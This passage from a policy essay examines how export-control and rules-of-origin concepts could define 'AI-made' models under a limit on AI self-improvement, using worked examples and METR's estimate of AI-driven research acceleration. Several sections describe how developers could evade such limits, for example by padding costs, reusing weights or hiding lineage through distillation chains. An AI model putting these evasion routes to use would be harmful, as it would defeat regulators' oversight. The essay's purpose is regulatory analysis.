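Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses an American etching machine to make an AI chip for a customer in Malaysia. The chip's American content is 0%, but the regulations still apply. The seller must check the licence requirements, which changed on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the new rule kept the worldwide scope of the chip provision and added Malaysia and four other countries to those for which such chips need a licence. Customers with American headquarters are covered by an exception. The same chip sold to an ordinary customer in Norway would usually need no licence, although the regulations would still cover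 it.

The rule can also follow a longer chain of production. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added versions of the rule for chip-making equipment, to make it harder for certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips. These versions can cover a foreign machine because it contains one chip from a factory that relies on equipment made with the help of American know-how.

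The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a direct product rule for AI models. It introduced controls on the private weights of certain advanced models. A foreign model of that kind was covered if its developer had trained it on controlled chips, and it stayed covered after fine-tuning or compression. The government never enforced the framework. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, formally rescinded it and removed the product category on which the model-weights provision depended.

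That provision is still a useful precedent for drafting because it shows how a legislator can define a controlled model by the equipment used to produce it, without working out how much the equipment contributed. But a limit on self-improvement would have to define the model by which AI systems helped develop it, rather than by which chips trained it, as the provision did.

### One controlled part in an airliner

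The State Department administers a separate set of American regulations for weapons and military parts. Stony Brook University's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* explains that if a manufacturer builds a listed military article into a larger product, that product becomes controlled too. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule, because officials look through the finished product to the part inside. According to Shipping Solutions, which sells export software, the rule is meant to stop a buyer from taking the product apart to get the controlled component.

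Boeing's dispute over the QRS-11, a small motion-sensing chip, shows how far the rule can extend. The chip was part of a flight instrument in some Boeing airliners and was also used in the guidance system of the Maverick missile (Gibson Dunn, 2006). The State Department had decided in 1993 that the chip's capabilities were inherently military. On its reading of the rules, the chip made the instrument a controlled article, which in turn made the airliner one. Boeing argued that its airliners were commercial goods under the Commerce Department's rules and needed no export licences.

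Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich, and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS 11 Penalties* (2006) puts the number of airliners at 94 between 2000 and 2003, including 19 that went to China. Boeing settled for $15 million. According to The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006), this was the largest fine any company had paid for violating the Arms Export Control Act, and it could have been $43 million.

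The chip made up a trivial share of an airliner's value and would have been far below a 10% threshold. FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners* reports that in 2004, after the industry petitioned for a change, officials reclassified the chip as a commercial item when packaged for civil aircraft.

A see-through rule for AI would classify any model with an AI contribution as AI-made. The rule would be easy to state and would leave developers no percentage to manipulate. But it would treat a model to which agents contributed one typo correction the same as a model that agents had built alone. The reason for the arms rule also applies only loosely to models, because nobody can remove an agent's corrections from a finished model and use them elsewhere, as a buyer can with a chip from an airliner.

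### Why a threshold can be zero

The Commerce Department's rules also set the threshold at zero, but only for particular combinations of item, destination and use. Some foreign encryption technology comes under the rules if it incorporates any controlled American encryption technology. Certain know-how about gas turbine engines is covered if it has been "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" abroad. Some chip-making machines are covered if they contain a single American chip of a listed type and are going to China.

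In these cases, price is a poor guide to importance. A control chip may account for a tiny fraction of a chip-making machine's cost, yet the machine may not run without it. An engineer might save years of experiments by consulting a turbine design for an afternoon. Neither contribution would reach a 25% threshold.

AI research can also produce large effects from small inputs. Suppose an agent spends $500 on computing and discovers a change to a training program that halves the cost of training. On a $1 billion project, the agent's work is 0.00005% of the budget. That is below any percentage threshold high enough to allow ordinary coding help.

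A rule modeled on export law could set the threshold at zero for a short list of contributions and use a percentage for the rest. The list might include training methods that AI systems devised and the scoring rules that determine which behavior reinforcement learning strengthens. Agents could still write routine code up to the general limit. This would resemble a process rule that names a few critical operations, and it would cover Model B if its agents had devised the post-training methods.

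Those contributions would be harder to find than an American chip, which has a part number and a supplier. An idea from an agent may pass through a conversation, a colleague's notes and several rewrites before it reaches the training program. A zero threshold leaves no allowance for honest mistakes in tracing it. The list would also need regular revision, because nobody knows in advance which small discoveries will matter.

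The zero threshold for one type of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns on chips, doesn't apply if the country that first exported the machine has put that equipment on its own control list. Japan did so in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024. The American rule therefore works partly as a backstop for cases where the exporting country has no control of its own. Governments that limited AI self-improvement could similarly exempt models from countries with equivalent rules, so that developers wouldn't have to satisfy several definitions of "AI-made" at once.

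A rule can also ignore content shares and exempt small customers instead. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres serving companies with headquarters in China, and covered American chips remain subject to it even inside foreign-made equipment. Morrison Foerster describes this as a see-through provision with no de minimis level. But the rule applies only when the data centre provides those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined computing capacity, so small customers are exempt regardless of the chips' American content. An AI rule could likewise exempt small projects regardless of the percentage of AI work in a model.

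### A 25% ceiling on AI content

Suppose a regulator adopts the general threshold and counts a model as AI-made if AI contributions exceed 25% of what it cost to build. Model C, at 30%, is AI-made, while Model A, at 5%, and Model B, at 2%, are not. A 10% threshold gives the same results, and a threshold of zero makes all three AI-made.

Model C's failure is partly defensible because so much of its training text came from an earlier model, but a human team did everything else. Model B passes more easily than either of the others, although agents led the stage that produced most of its gain. These results are nearly the opposite of what a rule meant to limit AI's role in making models more capable should produce.

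A lower ceiling wouldn't correct how the models rank. At 4%, Model A would fail as well, and Model B would still pass. Model B would fail only if the ceiling were below 2%, and almost any serious use of agents would exceed that.

The percentage limit also favours large developers. If its other costs stayed the same, Model A's developer could raise its spending on agents from $50 million to about $317 million before reaching 25%. Model C's developer exceeds the limit by spending $3 million on agents. It could pass, at exactly 25%, by spending another $2 million on computing it didn't need, without changing any of the AI-written text.

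Export officials can accept some of these oddities because the threshold is meant only to exempt foreign products with little American content from American licensing, and other rules cover the items that worry officials most. A cost ceiling for AI could similarly spare companies that use little AI from paperwork. By itself, it would be a poor way to decide which models are the product of self-improvement.

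### A direct product rule for AI

A direct product rule would cover the agents that a cost ceiling misses. A simple version might define a model as AI-made if its developer used an AI system to design, code or train it. Models A and B would both be AI-made, whatever their agents cost. Model C would not, because its team used no agents and the earlier model only supplied text. To include Model C, the rule would also have to cover AI-made inputs, just as the chip-equipment rules cover a machine because of a chip inside it.

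| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI content above 25% of cost | Passes | Passes | AI-made |
| AI content above 10% of cost | Passes | Passes | AI-made |
| Any AI content | AI-made | AI-made | AI-made |
| Direct product of an AI tool | AI-made | AI-made | Passes |
| Direct product of an AI tool, or trained on AI-written text | AI-made | AI-made | AI-made |

The draft fits agents better than a content percentage does, because agents are tools whose contribution need not remain in the finished model. It is also easier to apply, since an inspector would only have to establish that a developer used AI, and the developer couldn't change that finding by adjusting an internal price.

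The draft would also have to cover remote use, because developers often use AI through a cloud service and never possess a copy of the model. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export controls. A company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore rent time on them in another country until the November 2026 rule narrowed this gap. An AI rule limited to models that a company owned or had downloaded would have the same gap.

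The larger problem is that almost every current model would count as AI-made, because developers large and small now use AI to write code. Banning such models would end AI-assisted research.

Under export law, an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence, which suggests a partial answer. A broad direct product rule could require developers only to register the model and keep records of how they used AI. The regulator would still need another test to decide which registered models to restrict, and that test would have to draw the difficult line between assistance and self-improvement.

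### Limiting the rule to capable AI

The American rule covers only products of specified American technologies, and an AI version could likewise cover only models built with AI above a stated capability. If the threshold were the ability to complete at least half of a set of research tasks that would take a skilled person two to four hours, a team could use autocomplete or a weak coding assistant without its model counting as AI-made.

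This would remove many harmless cases, but the original problem would soon return if the line were fixed. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of that length in 2026, which would put them just below the line. Once they improved by four percentage points, nearly every new model the company built would count as AI-made, including those on which people still made the main decisions. A much higher line would delay this but allow more automation in the meantime.

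A relative line would stay useful for longer. It could cover AI significantly more capable than any model already in general use, which is close to how Amodei's waiting period works. The rule would apply to the newest systems until others caught up. That would slow the use of each new model to build the next, but it would treat last year's most capable agents as ordinary tools, even if thousands of them were running a company's research.

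Capability scores also reveal little about what an agent did on a particular project. Under the draft, a new model counts as AI-made if an engineer asks a highly capable model to explain one error message, but not if a thousand copies of a model just below the capability threshold design and run every experiment. The chip rule excludes trivial equipment by counting only machines that are *essential* to production. The November rule on data centres adds together the computing power of linked sites, so dividing it among them doesn't lower the total. An AI rule could do both by covering only projects where AI did essential work and by counting all the agents on a project together.

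With those additions, Model B would be AI-made if its agents were above the line, because leading post-training is clearly essential work. Model A would be harder to classify because, although its agents wrote 90% of the code, people might have written the same code more slowly, and lawyers could dispute whether work is essential if someone else could have done it. Testing machines count as essential equipment in a chip factory, so a regulator who followed that precedent closely might also treat agents that only monitored a training run as essential.

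The treatment of Model C would depend largely on the capability of the model that wrote its training text. A weak model can produce large amounts of useful training material, such as simple arithmetic exercises, and a capability limit would sensibly ignore that material. If a very capable model wrote the text, the rule would have to trace that model's contribution through the text into Model C.

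## Content inherited from earlier models

Developers usually build a new model partly from existing training code, text collections and sometimes the previous model's weights, all of which AI may have helped to make. Anyone drafting a limit on AI content therefore has to decide whether to count AI's contributions to this reused material or only those to the new work. Trade negotiators make the same decision about parts, because a part that counts as local may contain foreign materials.

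### An engine inside a car

Under *absorption*, also called roll-up, a part that meets its own origin rule counts as fully originating in any product made with it, even if the part contains foreign materials. Under *tracing*, those materials still count as foreign in the finished product.

Morley illustrates absorption with a car engine under the EU's trade agreement with Papua New Guinea and Fiji. Foreign materials may make up at most 40% of a car's price, and the same limit applies to its engine. Suppose a car sells for $20,000, its locally made engine is worth $5,000, and the rest of the car contains $7,000 of foreign materials. The table compares two slightly different engines.

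| Foreign materials in the engine | Does the engine qualify? | Car's foreign content with tracing | Car's foreign content with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 (38%) | Yes | 44.5% | 35% |
| $2,100 (42%) | No | 45.5% | 60% |

The agreement uses absorption, so the car with the first engine qualifies. The second engine fails its own rule of origin, so it is treated as foreign and its whole $5,000 counts against the car. Absorption thus treats parts just under and just over the limit very differently, whereas under tracing the extra $200 would make little difference.

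Morley attributes the choice between absorption and tracing to the interests of the governments involved. Absorption lets more manufacturers qualify for lower tariffs, while tracing protects domestic producers who compete with them. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the USMCA replaced in 2020, used absorption for most goods and tracing for cars.

NAFTA traced only the car parts on a list that negotiators drew up in the early 1990s, and any part missing from the list counted as North American wherever it came from. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), the list stayed the same as cars changed, so more and more foreign parts counted as North American. The USMCA dropped the practice. A fixed list of AI contributions to trace could similarly leave new kinds of AI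 help uncounted.

Negotiators also decide whose inputs count as local. *Cumulation* lets a manufacturer count inputs from partner countries, such as the New Zealand milk powder in the Japanese chocolate bar. The EU's agreement with Papua New Guinea and Fiji extends this to dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, provided the manufacturer does more than minimal processing. The countries must also apply identical origin rules and have an agreement on administrative cooperation.

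Governments that limited AI content could use cumulation to accept one another's certified models as human-made inputs. They would need to keep the condition that all participating countries apply identical rules, or developers would get their base models from the most lenient country in the group.

### The dispute over core car parts

The United States, Mexico and Canada have disagreed since 2021 about whether absorption applies to the most valuable parts of a car. Under the USMCA, a car qualifies for duty-free treatment only if its "core parts" originate in North America. These are the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axle, suspension, steering and any advanced battery. The car as a whole must also have 75% regional value content.

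The governments disagreed about how the two requirements fit together. Mexico and Canada argued that once the core parts qualified, their full value counted as North American in the calculation for the whole car. The United States argued that the requirements were separate and that foreign materials inside the core parts still counted as foreign.

Suppose a car has a net cost of $30,000. Its core parts qualify as originating and account for $15,000 of that cost, including $3,000 of foreign materials. The rest of the car contains another $6,000 of foreign materials.

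- *American reading:* (30,000 − 9,000) ÷ 30,000 = 70%, so the car fails.
- *Mexican and Canadian reading:* (30,000 − 6,000) ÷ 30,000 = 80%, so the car passes.

Mexico asked for a dispute panel in January 2022 and Canada joined a week later. The panel ruled against the United States that December, and the governments published its report on 11 January 2023. The USMCA has no procedure for appealing such a ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA*.

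The United States lost but did not change its position, and Fortnam (2024) reported in *USTR sticks to USMCA auto rules interpretation despite panel verdict* that it did not intend to comply. USTR estimates that the Mexican and Canadian reading could mean 10 to 20 percent less North American content per vehicle. The estimate comes from the losing side and draws partly on confidential carmaker data, but the worked example shows that a difference of that size is plausible.

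Carmakers mainly wanted the dispute settled. In 2024 American and Canadian industry associations asked for a settlement with reasonable notice, without recommending a reading, but international carmakers wanted the United States to adopt the panel's reading. By July 2026 the three governments still had no agreement, and ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review* notes that Mexico regards the ruling as not fully implemented.

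Talks have continued since. BNN Bloomberg's *Mexico wants lower U.S. autos, metals tariffs, exemptions from future duties* (2026) reports that in early December Mexico's ambassador to Washington said an interim trade deal was possible by mid-month if the United States lowered its tariffs on cars and metals and exempted Mexico from certain future duties.

Experienced negotiators wrote detailed formulas for these parts, but their governments still disagreed about whether the result of one calculation carried over into the next. Anyone drafting an AI limit would need to settle this explicitly, because AI models succeed one another much faster than car designs do.

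### Five generations of a model

Suppose people build the first model without AI assistance. Each later generation keeps 60% of the content of the one before, and the other 40% is new. AI does half of the new work, so new AI work makes up 20% of each later generation. The maximum allowed AI content is 40%.

| Generation | AI content from new work | AI content inherited, with tracing | Total with tracing | Total with absorption |
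|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 12% | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 19.2% | 39.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 23.5% | 43.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 26.1% | 46.1% | 20% |

The fourth generation exceeds the limit under tracing, but no generation ever does under absorption. The first model has 20% AI content and passes, so under absorption everything the second model inherits from it counts as human, and the same thing happens at each later step.

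The traced figure follows a simple formula. If *p* is AI's share of the new work and *r* is the share of content that each generation keeps, AI content after *n* generations is

*p* × (1 − *rⁿ*).

As *n* grows, *rⁿ* shrinks towards zero and AI content approaches *p*, which is 50% here. The amount of reuse affects only how quickly this happens. If a developer kept 90% of each model instead of 60%, AI content would first exceed the 40% limit in the sixteenth generation.

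Absorption looks worse if AI does all the new work. Each model would then count as exactly 40% AI and never exceed the limit. By the fourth generation, only 13% of the content would come from the original human team, but 60% would still count as human under the rule. With tracing, the second generation would already count as 64% AI.

Absorption can also be too strict. If a model exceeded the limit, everything its successor inherited would count as AI content, like the engine with $2,100 of foreign materials. A successor that kept 60% of that model would fail even if people did all the new work. With tracing, such a successor to the model with 43.5% AI content would have 26.1%.

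Tracing therefore suits a limit on self-improvement better, since the worry is contributions that build up over generations. But it reacts slowly, because it works like a moving average. In this example, the newest generation's work has a weight of 40%, the previous generation's 24% and the one before that 14.4%. If a company's agents had just taken over all its research, its AI share could still look moderate for a while because its older models were built with less AI work.

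It is harder to say what "60% of the content" means for a real model. A version history shows which lines of code survive from one model to the next, and a data inventory shows which documents do. Weights can't be separated this way because further training changes a vast number of them slightly, so nobody can point to the 60% that remain. A successor might keep nine tenths of the code, two thirds of the text and none of the weights, and there is no obvious way to add those up. Measuring content in costs or computing operations would give a total, but those units would have the same weaknesses as in any content formula.

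### Where the history stops

Tracing also needs a stopping point. If an agent writes part of a training program, its developer could argue that the program is indirectly human work because people built the agent. Other AI systems may have helped build the agent, but the first AI systems had only human makers, so every chain ends with people. A regulator who traced each AI system back to its original makers would find 100% human content in every model, including one that agents had designed and trained by themselves.

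Trade law avoids this kind of regress by setting a starting point. From July 2027, steel will count towards the USMCA's purchase requirement for carmakers only if almost all the steelmaking, from the first melting to the coating, took place in North America. The rule doesn't cover anything before the melting, so the iron ore and scrap can come from anywhere.

An AI rule could similarly begin at the AI system and count whatever the system writes or decides as AI content, no matter who built it. The facts don't determine this starting point, so legislators would have to write it into the rule.

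Even with that provision, an earlier model can enter the calculation in two ways. It can be a worker that produced something for the new model, or an ancestor whose content the new model inherits. Model C shows how much this matters. An earlier model wrote $3 million of text for a project that cost $10 million. If that earlier model has 20% AI content, Model C's figure could be any of these:

| Treatment of the text | Model C's AI content |
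|---|---|
| Work by an AI system | 30% |
| Content inherited from the earlier model, with tracing | 6% |
| Content inherited from the earlier model, with absorption | 0% |

The first treatment is the most sensible, because the earlier model generated the text, not the people who built it. A developer who continues training an old model's weights, however, is reusing what the earlier team made, and it seems fair to carry forward only the AI share of their work.

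But this lets developers pass on the same abilities in two ways that count differently. If a company distils the old model, all the text that model generates counts as AI content, whereas only 20% of what the new model inherits counts if the company starts from the old model's weights. A company close to the limit would reuse the weights whenever it could.

### What tests of lineage can detect

Tracing depends on knowing a model's ancestors, which a developer may not disclose. Researchers have built tests for signs of descent in the models themselves. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents one that needs no access to a model's weights or training records. It relies on a fine-tuned model's tendency to keep answering somewhat like its parent.

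The tester sends many short random prompts to the suspected descendant and its supposed parent, and compares the next token (a word or piece of a word) that each produces. Prompts like "To be or not to" don't help, because almost any model will continue them the same way. The tester then repeats the comparison between the suspected descendant and several unrelated "control" models. Suppose the suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 480. The tester uses a statistical test to check whether a gap of that size is likely to be chance, and concludes that the suspect is a descendant only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more than with every control.

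Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Of the pairs the test flagged, 90–95% were parent and descendant, and the test found 80–90% of all such pairs. These are good results for a test that uses only a model's answers. But frontier models are far larger, and a smaller share of flags would be correct if true descendants were rarer among the models a regulator checked than in the benchmarks.

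The test can miss a descendant after heavy retraining, and it can wrongly link two models that learned from similar data. It also assumes the developer isn't trying to defeat it. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test for cases where the examiner controls the older model and can see its scores for each possible next token. In these cases, the developer of the suspected descendant may know the general method but not the particular prompts. A company that could lose permission to use its model would have good reason to try different ways of hiding the model's ancestry, so results from cooperative settings are probably optimistic.

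A test also needs a definition of descent. The technology company Cisco offers one in its Model Provenance Constitution, which links two models only if a causal chain connects their weights. Fine-tuning, distillation, compression, merging and any sequence of them create a link, but shared architecture or training data does not. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats the models as independent, because a false accusation does immediate damage while other checks may catch a missed link. China's customs rule does the opposite and counts materials of unknown origin as foreign. That approach would make more sense for a limit that developers have a reason to evade.

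Cisco's links between models have no percentages. If each model in the example above started from the previous one's weights, the fifth generation is a descendant of the first, even if almost nothing of the first remains. A lineage test can therefore show a regulator which ancestors to investigate, but tracing requires knowing how much each one contributed.

In *Models Don't Have Passports*, Cisco and the company VAIL examined whether a model's lineage can still be detected after another company retrains and renames it. NVIDIA has disclosed that some of its Nemotron models use weights from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Others use weights from NVIDIA itself or from Meta. Cisco compared models' weights and VAIL compared their behaviour. Each counted how often Qwen models were among the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotron models.

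| Method | Models in the catalogue | Qwen's share of the catalogue | Qwen's share of the closest matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, from weights | 184 | 12.0% | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| VAIL, from behaviour | 1,159 | 14.9% | 28.1% | 1.89 |

Both methods found more Qwen matches than chance would predict, and both ranked the Qwen-based Nemotron models as closer to Qwen than the other two groups were. Comparisons with Google and Meta models showed no such consistent pattern. Traces of a model's ancestry can therefore remain after it is retrained and renamed. The signal is clear for a group of models but weak for any single one, since under both methods more than 70% of the closest matches were not Qwen models. Cisco treats similarity as evidence of descent, not proof, because shared data or a shared teacher model can also make models alike.

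### Lineage that fades

Distillation is harder to detect when it runs through several generations of models. In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) consider a chain in which one model is trained on copyrighted books, its filtered outputs train a second model, and the second model's outputs train a third. Each step spreads the original material more thinly through the new model's weights. They argue that the chain eventually becomes "too attenuated to trace" and that any remaining resemblance to the books looks like coincidence.

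Earlier research found that models can deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on AI-written text, which might limit the length of such a chain. Mukherjee and Chang reply that filtering and feedback can prevent this deterioration. They argue that detection becomes practically impossible, but they don't measure it. Cisco and VAIL's results don't refute their claim, because those Nemotron models inherited weights directly, and a signal that is already weak in that case could well disappear after several rounds of training on text alone.

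Mukherjee and Chang propose relying less on detection. If a court finds that a model's training infringed copyright, later models "principally derived" from its outputs or distilled weights would be presumed tainted. Their developers could rebut the presumption by showing an independent, lawful lineage or by rebuilding the model to remove the problem. Whether a model is principally derived would depend on how much of its training data came from the earlier model and whether that data gave it a core ability.

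An AI limit could use a similar presumption. Model C, with 70% of its training text from an earlier model, would count as AI-made unless its developer showed otherwise. The presumption would also apply to Model C's successors if they were trained the same way, even after no statistical trace of the first model remained. But such strict rules can discourage useful work. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that objection in copyright law, and it applies here to a small team that uses AI-written exercises because it can't afford to commission its own.

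### Help that leaves no descendants

All these methods test for weights or outputs that passed from one model to another, but much AI assistance involves neither. Cisco classes the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2 as independent because neither was derived from the other's weights. By this definition, they would still be independent if one AI agent had written the training code for both.

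Ideas are even harder to find. In the earlier example, an agent makes a $500 discovery that halves the cost of training. An engineer can use that discovery to train a new model from random weights on text that people wrote. The new model contains none of the agent's weights or words, so a lineage test would correctly find no relationship between the two, even though the agent made the new model much cheaper to build.

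The same gap affects the invented models. If Model A's developer trained it from scratch on human text, a lineage test would find no trace of the agents that wrote 90% of its code. For Model B, the test would link the finished model to its human-led base model but would not detect the agents that led post-training. Only Model C, which people built without agents, has an AI ancestor that the test might find. If a company let its agents redesign the training method for ten generations but trained each model from scratch on human text, an accurate lineage test would find ten unrelated models.

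## Cost shares, causes and danger

Every content percentage depends on dividing a whole into parts that add up to it, and a price can always be divided this way. The build-down and build-up formulas give different figures for the local content of a $500 bicycle, but under either formula the total content can't exceed $500.

Capability has no price, and developers measure it with tests instead. Test points aren't equal units like dollars, since going from 56 to 60 may be much harder than going from 40 to 44. Even if every point were equally hard to gain, the shares of a gain attributed to each cause might not add up to 100%.

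### Dividing the credit for Model B

Model B scores 20 points higher than its predecessor, and 16 of those points appeared during AI-led post-training, which took 10% of the cost. Assigning credit by when the points appeared gives AI 80% and people 20%.

Those shares add up only because they follow the order of the stages. Suppose the developer also tries the same post-training on the predecessor and the score doesn't change, because the older network can't improve any further. There are now four scores to compare.

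| Starting model | Without AI-led post-training | With AI-led post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 40 | 40 |
| New base model | 44 | 60 |

Without the post-training, the score falls from 60 to 44, losing 80% of the gain. Without the new base model, it falls to 40, losing the whole gain. If each stage causes whatever would be lost without it, the two together caused 180% of the gain.

The problem is clearest if the new base model also scores 40 before post-training. Removing either stage then loses all 20 points, so each caused 100% of the gain, just as each key is necessary to open a vault that requires two.

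A regulator could insist on shares that add up to 100% and split the gain equally. A more general method is to average what each stage adds when it comes first and when it comes last, which game theorists call the Shapley value. In the table, the base model adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes last, an average of 12. Post-training adds 0 or 16, an average of 8. AI's share is then 8 of the 20 points, or 40%.

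That figure is a convention, and nothing about Model B makes it more correct than 80%. It also depends on how the regulator counts stages. With two necessary stages, each gets half the credit. If the developer divides the human-led work into two necessary stages, such as preparing the data and running the pre-training, AI's share falls to a third even though the work itself hasn't changed.

The AI-attributable gain, the part that would not have occurred without AI assistance, avoids this kind of splitting. But its size depends on what would have happened without AI. If nobody had done the post-training, the gain is 16 points. If people had led the same stage and reached 56, it is 4 points. If they had reached 60 six months later, AI made no lasting difference to the score but saved six months. Those six months could matter more than the points for a limit on self-improvement, so it makes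 sense to measure how much AI speeds up progress.

### When cost shares do track effects

Under some conditions, an input's share of the cost shows how much it matters. Economists measure an input's importance by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build their models of AI progress from elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They list one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help fill in as how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI for research.

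A standard result in economics connects those spending shares to elasticities:

*elasticity of output with respect to input i* = *cᵢ* ÷ *C*

Here *cᵢ* is spending on input *i* and *C* is total spending. If a company has divided its budget as well as possible, the last dollar brings the same gain whichever input it is spent on, because otherwise the company could do better by moving money. Raising every input by 1% costs 1% of *C* and, if output grows in proportion, raises output by 1%. Raising only input *i* by 1% costs 1% of *cᵢ*, so it brings *cᵢ* ÷ *C* of that gain.

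Agents account for $50 million of Model A's $1,000 million cost, so the formula gives 0.05, meaning that 1% more agent work would raise output by 0.05%. On these assumptions, 5% is a meaningful measure of AI's contribution.

The assumptions are hard to meet, though. The company must be free to move money between staff, chips and agents, but chips are scarce and good researchers take time to hire. It must pay a real price for each input, but a developer sets its own internal price for agents. Output must grow in proportion to inputs, but a benchmark score can't rise above 100. The company must also have divided its budget in the best way, which it probably hasn't if its use of agents is rising every month.

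Even when all the assumptions hold, the formula gives only the effect of slightly more or less agent work, while the AI-attributable gain depends on removing agents altogether. Fuel might be a quarter of an airline's costs, but without it the airline can't fly. Similarly, the $500 discovery that halves the cost of training is a tiny share of the project's costs, and the next $500 of agent work might achieve nothing, but the project would have cost far more without the discovery.

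### METR's estimate of AI's contribution

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most serious attempt so far to measure AI's causal contribution at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

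METR's access was unusually broad. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

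The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

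METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team shared that judgement, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its pace. METR was confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain it. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, so its tentative figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

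The 80% is a share of the extra progress, not of all progress. If the earlier pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. Eighty percent of 0.9 is 0.72, which is 38% of the current pace. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other figures, keeping the 80% fixed.

| Current pace, with the earlier pace as 1 | Acceleration | Part due to AI, at 80% | AI's share of current progress |
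|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 0.4 | 0.32 | 23% |
| 1.5 (bottom of interval) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 27% |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.9 | 0.72 | 38% |
| 2.8 (top of interval) | 1.8 | 1.44 | 51% |

These shares are probably too low, because AI was already helping during the earlier period. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code began to climb in 2025, months before that period ended. If AI had supplied a tenth of the earlier progress and still supplied that much, its share of current progress would be 0.82 ÷ 1.9, or 43%.

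METR's 80% could be right as an estimate of how much of the acceleration would be lost without AI, even if other causes were responsible for more than 20%. Suppose AI made progress 1.6 times as fast and other changes, such as hiring, made it 1.2 times as fast, for a combined pace of 1.92. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, which loses 78% of the acceleration. Without the other changes it would be 1.6, which loses 35%. These losses add up to 113% because AI also speeds up the work of newly hired researchers.

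### The twofold threshold

Anthropic already has a rule that depends on this kind of estimate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July 2026 version as having two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research.
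- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

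In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the threshold has been crossed. She also reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Part of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. The policy compares current progress with an earlier pace, while the August statement, as Benzinga reports it, compares it with what progress would be without AI. By METR's figures, the current pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

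Counting AI's help in the earlier period would narrow the difference. For AI to have doubled the current pace, progress without it would have to be 0.95, so AI would have had to supply another 0.23, or nearly a quarter of the earlier progress.

The ratio also depends on the policy's baseline, which is the *fastest* sustained pace before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025. A faster baseline would lower the ratio, and removing AI's help from the baseline would raise it.

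If one compares progress with and without AI, the twofold threshold is equivalent to a 50% content rule that counts effects instead of costs. When AI makes progress *k* times as fast, its share of progress is

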